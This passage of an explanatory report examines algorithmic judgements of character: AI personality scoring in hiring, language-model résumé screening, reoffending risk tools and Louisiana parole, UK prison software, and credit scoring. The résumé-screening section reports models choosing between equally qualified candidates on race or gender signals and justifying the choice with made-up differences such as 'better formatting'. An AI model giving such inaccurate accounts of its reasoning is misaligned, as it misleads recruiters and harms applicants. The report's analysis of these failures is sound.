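When Zhu and colleagues ran one model three times on the same transcripts, its conscientiousness scores had a reliability of 1.00, the maximum, but its best correlation with the questionnaire for that trait was only 0.21. A vendor could truthfully advertise such a product as perfectly repeatable, but rerunning a model on the same transcript doesn't test whether a second interview would lead to the same score.

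Training the models on the task didn't help much either. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, used 518 such interviews to test prompting, fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a statistical model built on numerical summaries of the text. Every correlation was below 0.26.

These were small or older models, and a questionnaire with two items per trait is not very reliable, which limits how strongly any scores can correlate with it. Asking better questions may also help. Matšenas and colleagues had a language model hold 20 short conversations with each participant, four for each trait. The conversations about conscientiousness, for example, covered something important the person had to get done that week. Correlations between the resulting scores and a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness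 to 0.58 for extraversion. But there were only 33 participants, and none of their jobs depended on the answers. With so few people, the correlation of 0.42 for conscientiousness is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7.

### From a questionnaire score to conduct

A questionnaire records only what people say about themselves, so a model could predict questionnaire scores very well and still be poor at predicting how people behave.

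*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested whether a language model could predict something closer to conduct, namely what people say they would do in moral and social dilemmas. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and the participants then answered 25 questions about such dilemmas. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, read each transcript and predicted the person's answers with 40.0% accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.2% with no information about the person, and always guessing the most popular answer would have been right 40.7% of the time.

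The interviews contained some information about personality, but little that bore on the dilemmas. The same transcripts raised the share of people whose Myers-Briggs type (one of 16 in a popular personality scheme) the model could identify within two guesses from 33% to 54%. But when Su and colleagues had a different model audit the errors on the dilemmas, it found in 85% of cases that nothing in the transcript distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives, so a more capable model would probably not have fixed this.

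The study has obvious limits. The dilemmas were hypothetical and had no right answer, so people of equally good character could disagree about them. They are less likely to disagree about stealing from a till. Longer interviews have also done better on other material. In work that Matšenas and colleagues cite, models built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people reproduced their survey answers with 85% accuracy. But many of the attitudes that surveys ask about come up naturally in a long interview, while whether someone would falsify a refund usually doesn't.

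Software that predicts applicants' scores on a personality questionnaire may predict their job performance much less well. In a rough calculation, the software's scores correlate at 0.37 with scores on a conscientiousness questionnaire, and those correlate at 0.21 with job performance, which is Sackett and colleagues' estimate. If the software predicts performance only through what the questionnaire measures, the two correlations multiply, giving about 0.08. Of two applicants, the one the software scored higher would then be the better worker 52% or 53% of the time.

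The software could do better than this if it picks up something useful that the questionnaire misses. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, suggests that machine scoring could avoid some of the faking and lack of self-awareness that distort questionnaires. But Campion, who broadly favours machine learning in hiring, also says that nobody has yet shown that machine-scored personality predicts job performance.

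### Personality from faces

The economists Guenzel, Kogan, Niessner and Shue used an algorithm to extract Big Five personality scores from the LinkedIn photographs of about 96,000 MBA graduates, without interviewing them. The scores predicted the rank of the graduates' business schools, their pay and how senior they became.

The scores predict career outcomes, which is evidence of a kind of criterion validity but much weaker evidence that they measure personality. A photograph also shows someone's age, ethnicity, looks and grooming, and whether they paid a photographer. If employers liked a certain kind of face, people with that face would earn more, and the algorithm's scores would correlate with pay for reasons unrelated to personality. An employer that screened applicants using the scores would then be repeating other employers' preferences. Statistical controls for age, race or attractiveness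 help, but only as far as researchers can measure those things.

Pay and seniority are also a poor test of character, because they depend heavily on how other people react to someone. A better test would use conduct that nobody who had seen the person's face could influence or record, such as whether they return an overpayment to an automated system. A claim about integrity would need its own evidence anyway, since a dishonest manager may be well paid.

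### When the same person gets different scores

Auditors can sometimes show that a tool is unreliable without knowing the applicant's true character. They score the same applicant twice, changing either nothing or something that shouldn't matter, and check whether the scores differ.

Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, audited two products with Rhea and others that build personality profiles from a person's résumé, LinkedIn page or posts on X. Stoyanovich explains in the ADM+S Centre's *AI personality tests for hiring are here. Now what?* (2024) that the profiles could vary quite a bit with properties of the input that had no bearing on personality. Such variation is error, and by the formula above, it lowers the highest correlation the score could have with anything.

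In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, which score how well a CV matches a job. It published the results in *Humanless Resources?* that July. The investigators created ten identical job listings and ten candidates with the same CV, and had each candidate apply to one listing. They also had all ten apply to a single listing, and repeated the exercise for a second type of job. Both platforms gave different scores to identical applications. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether a candidate got an interview or a rejection.

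The investigators then tried a CV that ChatGPT had written using the language of the job description. It named no employers or universities, but both platforms tended to score it higher than the human-written CV, which did. The most likely explanation is that the scores depend partly on how closely a CV repeats the job description's wording.

The test covered only two platforms and two kinds of job, so it is weak evidence of how common these faults are. Manatal also labels its AI features as beta. But match scores ought to be easier to get right than integrity scores, because the qualifications are written on the CV.

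### Résumé screening and the case for abstention

A stable score can still favour the wrong applicant, and this is hard to check because there is no agreed ranking of real applicants. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore constructed pairs of résumés in which one candidate had every qualification the other had and at least one more. They generated résumés that met the stated requirements of real job advertisements, then made a second version of each by removing one to three required qualifications or adding one to three preferred ones. They gave the pairs to nine language models, which could choose either candidate or abstain.

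This table shows how often some of the models chose the better-qualified candidate. Where there is a range, the result depended on which of two other models had written the résumés.

| Model | Pairs differing in one qualification | Pairs differing in three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
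| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Newer and larger models generally did better, and models have improved since the tested ones came out. But employers with a competitive pool may often have to choose between candidates who differ by only one qualification. Accuracy also fell by an average of 9 percentage points on real résumés from an online forum.

For the typical model, 93% of errors were abstentions, where it declined to choose even though one candidate was better. In the other 7%, it chose the worse candidate. Castleman and colleagues argue that abstaining is the right way to fail in high-stakes decisions, because an unnecessary abstention takes up some of a recruiter's time, while a wrong choice can deprive a qualified person of the job. This argument depends on a recruiter reviewing the abstentions. If the employer's system treats them as rejections, the applicant is no better off.

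The models were worse at abstaining when there was no reason to choose. When two equally qualified candidates differed only in signs of race or gender, most of the models picked a candidate more than 10% of the time instead of abstaining. Sometimes the explanation described the qualifications as equal and then cited a difference that didn't exist, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. This is worrying for character judgements because the evidence will often be too weak to support any verdict, and a recruiter who reads a fluent explanation may not realise that the model had no basis for its choice.

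Castleman and colleagues call their main measure criterion validity, but the term has a narrower meaning here than in research on integrity tests. The measure shows whether a model responds correctly to the qualifications it is given, not whether the chosen candidate does better at work. A similar test for integrity would be hard to build. Researchers can add a nursing certificate to one of two otherwise identical résumés, but they can't easily add honesty, because a dishonest applicant can write the same sentences as an honest one.

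### The case for machine scoring

The best evidence for hiring software is for scoring answers to job-related questions, a more modest task than judging character. An employer might ask every applicant how they would deal with an angry customer, have trained raters score a few thousand answers on a fixed scale, and train a model to reproduce the ratings.

Machine scoring can work well. Campion reviews nearly 20 studies since 2016 and concludes that machine scores agree with human raters about as closely as the raters agree with each other, with a correlation of around 0.60. The scores also predicted supervisors' ratings in several kinds of job, including call-centre and maintenance work, with observed correlations of around 0.20. Campion compares these to the correlations for tests of mental ability.

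*Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2023) provides some of this evidence from hiring systems in use. One of its studies covered 7,017 answers from applicants to more than 50 organisations. Two trained experts rated each answer on a single skill (providing exceptional service). The study tested whether a model trained on answers to some questions could score answers to others. Across the studies on scoring, models matched human judges in accuracy and reliability at much lower cost. An employer that couldn't afford to have people read thousands of written answers might therefore be able to replace a multiple-choice test with written questions that are closer to the job.

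Many members of Koenig's team worked for Amazon or for companies that sell assessments, which raises the same concern as the publishers' studies of integrity tests. Campion also gives 0.40 as the corrected figure for mental ability tests, well above Sackett and colleagues' estimates of 0.31 from older studies and 0.23 from studies done this century. A model that copies human raters will tend to copy the mistakes they share, and it can learn bias from their ratings, contrary to Campion's claim that machine learning is incapable of subjectivity and bias.

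Even so, the defence is strong for what it covers, and it fits Sackett and colleagues' finding that job-specific methods usually predict better than measures of general traits. But it doesn't extend easily to integrity. A short exercise can show how well someone handles a complaint, because most applicants will try their best and their best is informative. Sackett and colleagues distinguish this "maximum" performance from typical performance over a long period. Integrity is largely a matter of typical performance, particularly when nobody is watching, and almost any applicant can behave honestly during an interview.

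### What a claim about integrity would need

A vendor that says its software measures integrity should first define integrity and say what conduct would count against it. For a cashier, that conduct could reasonably include stealing from the till and falsifying refunds. If lateness also counts, the vendor may be selling a measure of conscientiousness under another name.

The vendor should then show that the same person gets about the same score in two interviews some weeks apart, and that the score doesn't change with the file format, the microphone or the applicant's nerves. The vendor should also show that the score predicts misconduct better than a cheap conscientiousness questionnaire, and that it doesn't mainly measure how fluently people talk. Agreement with trained interviewers wouldn't be enough, because the interviewers may not be able to recognise honesty either.

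The most important evidence would come from following real applicants. Employers would score every applicant, lock the scores away, hire without them, and track the conduct of the people they hire for a year or more. The people recording misconduct shouldn't know the scores, because they may watch low scorers more closely and so catch more of them. Since records miss so much misconduct, the study should also use cash audits and anonymous reports. The vendor should publish the share of false positives at its recommended cutoff and let outsiders check the data.

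Such a study would have to be large. Estimating a correlation to within 0.05 takes about 1,500 people, and if 5% of them commit serious misconduct, the result depends on only 75 cases. Few shops could run a study that size alone, but a vendor with many clients could.

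## Risk of reoffending and how it differs from character

Prison services can run the long follow-up studies that most hiring vendors lack. They know who left prison and when, and police records show whom officers arrested afterwards. Reoffending scores therefore rest on far more evidence than honesty scores, but they predict a recorded arrest rather than a trait of character.

### How developers build a score

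Developers start with people whose later history they already know. Philip Howard of the Ministry of Justice said his team, which works on the system in England and Wales, combines prison and probation records with data from the Police National Computer, then uses later entries in that database to see who reoffended. He was speaking in a podcast quoted in *UK*, an article by the civil-liberties group Statewatch.

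The Offender Group Reconviction Scale, a formula for predicting reoffending, uses a person's gender, type of offence, number of previous sanctions, age at the current conviction and age at the first sanction. It estimates the percentage chance of proven reoffending within one year and within two.

Many such tools use logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability *p*:

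log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

The *x*s are the inputs, and a computer calculates the weights (*a* and the *b*s) that best fit the past cases. In an invented example, *a* is −1, each previous conviction adds 0.1 and each year of age over 20 subtracts 0.04. A man of 25 with ten convictions gets a total of −0.2, which means a 45% chance of reoffending. With the same record at 65, his total would be −1.8 and his chance 14%.

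Developers then test the formula on cases they didn't use to fit it. According to LSU, the university whose researchers helped build Louisiana's TIGER score, newer versions for men and women go through ten-fold cross-validation. The developers split the past cases into ten parts, fit the formula on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested it on every part. This guards against a formula that works only on the data used to fit it. It can't show that the formula will still work in ten years, or that it suits a purpose its developers didn't intend.

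Risk tools usually count a new arrest or conviction as reoffending, because nobody has a record of every crime. Both measures miss crimes that the police never discover, and the police can arrest someone innocent. They also catch a larger share of offenders where they patrol heavily, so two people who behave identically in different neighbourhoods can have different recorded outcomes.

The last choice is where to set the cut-off. COMPAS, a commercial tool used by courts in several American states, scores defendants from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 mean low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024, *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*). Researchers often treat any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person will reoffend, although a 4 and a 5 may differ very little.

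People disagree about whether these tools are AI. Statewatch describes OASys, the wider assessment system in England and Wales, as using machine learning. McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, classify it as a statistical tool, not AI. The classification matters less to the prisoner than which facts the formula uses and what the authorities do with the result.

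### Inputs that a prisoner can change

Static inputs are facts that a prisoner can't improve, such as age at first arrest or number of past convictions. Dynamic inputs can change in either direction. Two other formulas in OASys, one for general reoffending and one for violence, start with the static score and add dynamic inputs such as accommodation, employability, drug misuse, temper control and attitudes. A prisoner who stops using drugs and arranges a place to live can lower his score. Nearly all the TIGER inputs that ProPublica listed are static.

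Dynamic inputs have drawbacks, even though they seem fairer. Staff have to judge a prisoner's attitudes, whereas a court record shows how many convictions he has. Prisoners told Statewatch that assessors had put false gang labels in their reports. Sobanan Narenthiran, a former prisoner, said others had warned him that talking freely about the risk factors in his life could reduce his chances of parole. A man who admits that he still craves heroin may therefore get a worse score than one who hides it, much as integrity tests penalise applicants who admit small thefts.

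Adding dynamic inputs may also improve predictions less than expected, because a long criminal record already reflects years of addiction or unstable housing. But even if they added no accuracy, one reason to include them would be that they give prisoners something to work for.

### From a rate to a verdict on a person

People often move through three claims without noticing that they differ:

1. People with a record like this man's reoffend at a rate of 40%.
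2. This man is dangerous.
3. This man is bad.

A good follow-up study can support a claim about a group's rate of reoffending. Experts told ProPublica that a tool like TIGER may correctly predict that 40 out of 100 people will reoffend but can't identify which 40. Taken alone, this objection would count equally against a doctor's prognosis or a parole board's hunch. If a man's record is all anyone knows about him, 40% is a sensible estimate of his chance of reoffending.

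A risk score usually leaves out some of what is known about a person. The same man may belong to the group of people with four drug convictions, the group over 65 and the group who have completed treatment, and each group has its own reoffending rate. The score reflects only the groups that its inputs define. Treating it as his individual risk assumes that nothing left out of the formula would change the estimate much.

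Calling someone "dangerous" is also a claim about how much harm they might do. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) checked COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, and counted new offences as minor as driving with an expired licence. Someone can be very likely to commit an offence like that and still pose little threat to anyone.

Inferring bad character from a high risk of reoffending requires a claim about why the person would offend, and the formula doesn't contain one. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, but being young is not a character flaw. The OASys violence formula includes current or pending psychiatric treatment, which is a sign of illness. Homelessness may raise a person's risk without making his motives any worse. A low score doesn't show good character either. A financial adviser caught at 60 after cheating pensioners for decades has one conviction and a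 late first sanction, so he could well get a low score even if he feels no remorse for the fraud.

Two cases in *Machine Bias* show that a risk score can differ greatly from a moral ranking. Brisha Borden, who was 18, and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter from the street and dropped them when the child's mother came running. Borden's record consisted of juvenile misdemeanours, and COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and had convictions for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and received a 3. Over the next two years, Borden was not charged with any new crimes, while Prater broke into a warehouse and went to prison for eight years. Journalists chose this pair because the scores were wrong, so the pair is weak evidence of how often COMPAS errs. But few people would have called Borden the worse person even if the predictions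 had come true.

### What the errors look like in 1,000 prisoners

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 prisoners would reoffend after release. A score catches 70% of them and clears 70% of the rest:

| | Would reoffend | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 240 | 380 |
| Cleared | 60 | 560 | 620 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 380 people the score flags, 240 (63%) would not have reoffended. The score is still informative, since 37% of the flagged group would reoffend, compared with about 10% of the cleared group. A prison service with 380 places on a drug programme would have good reason to offer them to the flagged prisoners. If it instead refuses to release those prisoners, it holds 240 people who would not have reoffended in order to hold 140 who would.

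The score is correct for 700 of the 1,000 people. Predicting that nobody will reoffend would be correct for 800, but it would be useless because it would identify none of the 200 who do. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the base rate of reoffending.

A stricter cut-off has limited benefit. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, a cut-off that clears 90% of the harmless prisoners would identify only about 41% of those who would reoffend. It would flag about 162 people, about half of them harmless, and clear 118 who would go on to reoffend. Which cut-off is better depends on how many harmless people a state is willing to keep in prison to prevent one new offence, and on how serious that offence would be, so statistics can't settle the choice. Legislators who write "low risk only" into a law are making this trade-off, usually without giving a number.

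### How accurate COMPAS is

Angwin and colleagues obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and followed them for two years. Of those it marked as likely to reoffend, 61% were arrested again. The base rate was 47.6% in Mallari and colleagues' sample of 1,000 of these defendants, so those marked as likely to reoffend were only modestly more likely than average to do so. Of those marked as likely to commit a violent crime, 20% did so. Angwin and colleagues call this "remarkably unreliable", though the low base rate of violent crime would lower the figure for any score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the whole analysis, including its findings on race, which raise separate questions of equal treatment.

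Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that people with little or no experience of criminal justice predicted reoffending about as accurately as Northpointe's COMPAS software. They recruited participants through an online marketplace for small tasks and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 defendants, giving age, sex, current charge and past offences. Twenty people judged each defendant, and the majority vote counted as the group's prediction. The group was right about 67% of the time and COMPAS about 65%.

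Dressel and Farid also built a formula with only two inputs, age and number of past convictions. It did about as well as COMPAS, which by their count has 137 inputs. (The company replied that most of those concern a defendant's needs and that the risk score uses only six.) Those two facts seem to contain most of what a criminal record reveals about rearrest. The finding is a good reason to doubt that a more complex formula measures anything deeper about a person, though it doesn't show that COMPAS is useless.

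The finding about lay people turned out to be less general. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly identical results under similar conditions. In three other datasets, however, algorithms beat people. The gap was especially large when participants didn't learn after each answer whether they had been right, as participants in the original study did. Immediate feedback teaches people the base rate, and a parole board never gets it. It may wait years to learn how a release turned out, and it learns nothing about the people it keeps in. (Language models, on the evidence of Mallari and colleagues, did no better than lay people on the COMPAS data.)

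Risk tools also go out of date. If everyone's true risk falls by a quarter, a score can still rank people well, but its percentages will be too high. An official evaluation of OASys, quoted by Statewatch, found that actual proven reoffending was significantly below the predicted rate. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues cite work from 2024 on the need to revalidate the tools as patterns of offending change. If a law ties a consequence to a fixed cut-off score, an outdated formula can keep people in prison who would fall below the cut-off under an updated one.

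### Formulas against human judgement

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled in Illinois and scored them on 21 factors to predict who would break parole. The psychologist Paul Meehl made the general case for predicting with formulas in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared "clinical" prediction, in which a professional weighs the facts in their head, with "statistical" prediction, in which a formula weighs them. In the roughly twenty studies then available, the formula almost always did as well or better.

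In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than professionals on average. They were substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the professionals were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. Even experienced professionals were less accurate than the formulas. The professionals did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, which is worrying for parole because a hearing is largely an interview. A likely reason for the formulas' advantage is that they give the same fact the same weight every time, while a person may give too much weight to a tearful apology or an insolent tone.

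Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011) analysed 1,112 Israeli parole rulings and found that the share of favourable ones fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero, then returned to about 65% after a meal break. This well-known result seems to offer a more dramatic reason to distrust human judges, and many readers concluded that hunger makes judges more likely to deny parole.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases wasn't random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, tended to come last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for whether prisoners had lawyers. Andreas Glöckner later pointed out that favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch could produce much of the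 drop without being harsher. The study is therefore poor evidence that hunger determines who gets parole.

The evidence of inconsistency is better in Louisiana, where parole board members are assigned to cases at random. ProPublica found in a later report that two of the governor's appointees voted for parole in about 21% of their cases, while the board's chair did so at nearly twice that rate. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between prisoners explain a gap that large, though ProPublica didn't publish the number of votes behind each figure. A single vote against parole now blocks release, so a prisoner's chances depend heavily on which members hear his case.

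Meehl's argument about prediction is strong. Someone who only wants to know who will be rearrested should start from a formula, and a board that ignored TIGER would probably predict worse. But the studies compare ways of combining evidence, so they don't support ignoring evidence that arrived after the prisoner's conviction or turning a probability into a ban.

### Louisiana since the 2024 law

Seven national experts told ProPublica that Louisiana is the only state that uses risk scores to automatically make large parts of its prison population ineligible for parole. According to the Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), scores were still making people ineligible in the 2025 fiscal year.

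Parole has fallen sharply since the law passed. ProPublica reported that the board freed 185 prisoners in the first two years of Governor Jeff Landry's term, compared with 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share of applicants granted parole fell from about half to just over a quarter. The risk score is only one cause. ProPublica tied at least 70 cancelled hearings directly to it in the first four and a half months. The same changes also require a clean disciplinary record for three years instead of one, and a unanimous vote. The board's director, Francis Abbott, points out that laws passed in 2017 had already let many of the easier cases out.

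Many of the people whom the score bars from parole will leave prison anyway, on a date that the law sets in return for good behaviour. For them, the score only delays release, so the public gains some months or years of protection but loses the board's chance to question them first. The board now reviews the risks and needs of some of these prisoners to decide whether they should have special conditions of supervision, which is closer to what TIGER's creators intended.

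The bar has an exception. ProPublica reported that at hearings in August 2025, the board could parole prisoners for deportation without a low-risk score. A deported person is presumably as likely to reoffend as before, but somewhere else, so one can defend the exception on the ground that he is no longer a risk to Louisiana.

### Michigan's pilot

Michigan's new system is meant to help assign prisoners to one of four security levels, not to inform release decisions. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reported that the state would begin testing it in selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. A prisoner's security level affects how freely he can move around and whether he can get vocational training or higher education. Recidiviz, a non-profit technology organisation, helped to develop the system. Because the system uses continuously updated data, its results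 could reflect recent conduct, which TIGER's can't. Recidiviz says its wider platform uses AI, but Michigan hasn't described the classification tool itself as AI.

Officials expect the new system's predictions of future violence to be about 30% more accurate, but their announcement doesn't explain the figure. If the old system was right about 70 prisoners in 100, the new one might be right about 91. Or it might make 30% fewer errors and be right about 79. The figure could also describe only the men flagged as likely to be violent. If 10 in 100 of those flagged by the old system became violent, 13 in 100 of those flagged by the new one might, and the other 87 would not.

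The pilot may not easily settle the matter, because the prediction affects where a man is housed, and a man in a high-security unit has fewer chances to attack anyone. If he has a quiet year, nobody can tell from the incident log whether the prediction was wrong or the placement worked. Michigan could learn more by scoring everyone under both systems and comparing the men whose results differ before it moves any of them.

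### What AI does in the UK's early releases

Software does not choose which prisoners leave early in England and Wales, though the headline of The National's October 2026 article, *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI*, could suggest that it does. The sentence and the offence determine the release date. The Institute for Government's *How will the new prison early release scheme work?* explains that, under rules that took effect on 1 October, most adults with a standard fixed sentence leave after a third of it, and a second group leaves after half. Prisoners don't have to show that they have reformed, though an adjudicator can add days for serious misconduct.

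The AI works on the paperwork. The UK government lists tools that extract key information from courts' warrant emails, so that each warrant quickly reaches the right prison, and tools that link records about the same prisoner. A separate digital calculator works out release dates. These tools are meant to prevent prisoners from being released by mistake. Their errors can matter a great deal to a prisoner, but a wrong date is a clerical error, not a judgement about him. The Parole Board still decides on early release for prisoners whom a court has judged dangerous, as the Lord Chancellor, Norris (2026), told a parliamentary committee in August.

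After release, AI also records what people say to probation officers. Justice Transcribe turns supervision meetings into notes and summaries, and the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* counts over 1.5 million meetings between October 2025 and September 2026. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports an official estimate that the tool could save 450,000 staff hours a year. It gives no risk score, but if a summary changes "I was tempted to drink" to "he has been drinking", an officer may rely on that summary months later when deciding whether to send him back to prison.

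More predictive uses may follow. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe a proposal, in the government's 2025 sentencing review, to use AI tools to analyse behaviour and compliance history and help decide who is suitable for a sentence in the community.

### An old man with a fixed record

Calvin Alexander, the nearly blind 70-year-old who lost his parole hearing, is a hard case for any formula, and an exception that Meehl described may apply to him. If a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Meehl also thought that such facts are rarer than professionals believe, and that people who look for exceptions will find too many.

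Alexander is also diabetic and has poor circulation. His record is for drug offences and breaking a curfew, which his illnesses make harder but don't rule out. If his crimes had been burglaries, his health would be almost enough to conclude that he won't reoffend.

Alexander's age is better evidence. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2017 that, over eight years, police rearrested 13% of federal prisoners released at 65 or older, compared with 68% of those released before 21. Rearrest rates also fell with age among people with long records. A formula that includes present age, like the invented one above, would account for this, but one that includes only age at first arrest would give him the same score at 70 as at 40. ProPublica's list of TIGER's inputs includes age at first arrest but not health.

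The stakes also differ from those in an average case. If Alexander were released and started using drugs again, he would probably be the main person harmed, but he may never live with the daughter he has only recently come to know if he stays in prison. A cut-off based on the chance of reoffending in any way treats him the same as a 30-year-old man with the same score whose next offence might be an armed robbery.

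The obvious remedy is to let a parole board hear prisoners who are very old or seriously ill, whatever their score. The board could still refuse, and it would have to say which fact about the prisoner the formula had missed. Broader powers to override scores are riskier because people may use them badly.

### Remorse and rehabilitation

Parole boards have traditionally considered whether a prisoner has changed, which no risk score measures. Tony Marabella, a former judge who served on Louisiana's board, told ProPublica that he gave more weight to disciplinary records and completed programmes than to a moderate risk rating. He also considered whether the warden or the victims supported release. Pearl Wise, another former member, said that prisoners show over time that they are no longer the person the court sentenced.

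"Rehabilitated" can mean at least three things here: that someone has finished courses, that his values or habits have changed, or that he is now less likely to offend. One can be true without the others. A man may finish every course because the prison rewards attendance, and another may become less likely to offend only because he has developed arthritis.

Remorse is different again, because it involves recognising that one did wrong, feeling pain over what it did to others, and wanting to make amends. Tyrone Charles, who had spent three decades in prison for an armed robbery he committed at 20, apologised to his victim, the police and his own family at his hearing in July 2025. One panel member voted no, so he stayed in prison. The panel could not measure whether he meant his apology, and every prisoner who appears before it has a reason to sound sorry.

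TIGER has no input for remorse, as far as ProPublica's account shows. OASys comes closer with its section on attitudes, but that section records an assessor's opinion of the person's attitudes.

Research on whether remorse predicts conduct is mixed. In a 2005 review, Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon found that denying the crime or lacking empathy for the victim had little or no relation to reoffending among sexual offenders. But June Tangney and colleagues (2014) followed several hundred people after they left an American jail and found that those more prone to guilt reoffended less in the first year. Their participants were answering researchers' questions, and their answers did not affect when they were released, so the result may not carry over to apologies at a hearing.

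A parole board might care about remorse even if remorse didn't predict reoffending. Some people think that a prisoner who faces up to what he did deserves mercy, or that his victims deserve an acknowledgement before he goes free. These are moral reasons, and a more accurate risk score wouldn't remove them. But a board that relies on them should say so, and not present its view of a prisoner's sincerity as an estimate of his risk to the public. It should also allow for the possibility that a prisoner is innocent, because an innocent prisoner can't honestly express remorse for the crime, and his refusal may look like a lack of insight.

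Rehabilitation is a fair test only if prisoners have a chance to pass it. The British government first described its new release scheme as "earned progression". The Institute for Government argues that making prisoners actually earn release would be unfair at present, because they have very limited access to work and education. A man on a waiting list for a drug course would have much the same empty file as a man who never applied.

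## Trust inferred from records and online behaviour: lending and platforms

An empty credit file is also a problem for Rafiq, who has never had a loan and wants to borrow $6,000 for a van. A lender needs to know whether he will be able to make the monthly payments and whether he will be willing to. Payslips and bank statements help answer the first question. The second is about willingness to repay, which lenders used to call character.

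### How willingness to repay became character

The Mercantile Agency, which opened in New York in 1841, paid local correspondents to report on shopkeepers' honesty, drinking and marriages as well as their assets. Bankers later spoke of the "three Cs" of credit: character, capacity and capital. *Trust and Credit* (Duarte, Siegel and Young, 2012) quotes J. P. Morgan's remark that a man he did not trust could not get money from him "on all the bonds in Christendom".

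In their 2008 working paper, the same economists define trustworthiness as a borrower's willingness to meet an obligation. Creditworthiness is broader because it also includes the ability to meet it. A missed payment looks the same on a credit record whether the borrower was unwilling or unable to pay.

Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel (2023) tried to separate inability to pay from unwillingness among American homeowners who owed more than their houses were worth. These owners could gain by defaulting even if they could afford the payments, so unwillingness should be easiest to find among them. Only 6% of their defaults came from that incentive alone, while 70% came solely from events such as losing a job, and the rest required both. Treating one of these defaults as a sign of dishonesty would usually have been wrong, though people with unsecured loans may behave differently.

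### What a credit score contains

FICO is the best-known American credit score. *When Words Sweat* (Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein, 2019) cites a company figure that 90% of the country's financial institutions use it. The score ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt within two years. According to FICO, it is based roughly 35% on payment history, 30% on the amount owed, 15% on the length of the credit history, and 10% each on new credit and the mix of debts.

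The score leaves out income, savings, occupation and address, as well as race, sex and marital status. A surgeon who has always paid cash may therefore have no score.

Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) note in *On the Rise of FinTechs* that a German credit bureau may use gender, age and past addresses, which American law bars from credit scores.

"Alternative data" usually means any data that the main credit bureaus don't use. The term covers two different kinds of evidence. Rent payments and bank transactions show whether someone meets regular bills, which is close to what a lender wants to predict. Browser history and social media activity may correlate with repayment, but they don't show whether someone pays their bills. Payment and bank data have good support as predictors. In 2019 the research group FinRegLab examined data from six lenders and found that bank-account information generally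 predicted repayment about as well as traditional scores. Credit scores are also starting to include newer kinds of debt. In June 2025 FICO announced versions that count "buy now, pay later" loans.

### What softer signals predict

Much of the research on softer signals uses data from Prosper, an American website where, in its early years, strangers bid to fund parts of each other's loans. Borrowers could add a photograph and explain why they needed the money. Researchers usually judge a predictive score by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid as safer than a randomly chosen one who defaulted. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%.

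| Signal | AUC of the signal | AUC of standard data | AUC of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate set by Prosper's lenders | 68% | 63% (exact credit score) | not given |
| Wording of Prosper loan requests | 67% | 71% (financial and demographic data) | 73% |
| Digital footprint at a German online shop | 70% | 68% (credit bureau score) | 74% |

The figures in the first row come from *Screening Peers Softly* (Iyer, Khwaja and colleagues, 2016), a study of 194,033 loan requests from 2007 and 2008. Lenders funded 17,212 of them. Lenders saw a borrower's broad credit category but not the exact score, which the researchers had. Even so, the interest rate that lenders settled on predicted default better than the exact score did. Iyer and colleagues describe this as 45% greater accuracy because they measure accuracy as improvement over chance.

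The lenders also saw financial facts such as income and past delinquencies, so their success is not good evidence that ordinary people can sense character. A formula using only standard financial information reached 71%, and adding the softer facts that the researchers could code raised it by less than half a point. Most of that gain came from the highest interest rate a borrower offered to pay, which probably reflects how badly they needed the money and what other lenders had told them. The lenders may have learned more from photographs and free text, particularly about borrowers with weak credit.

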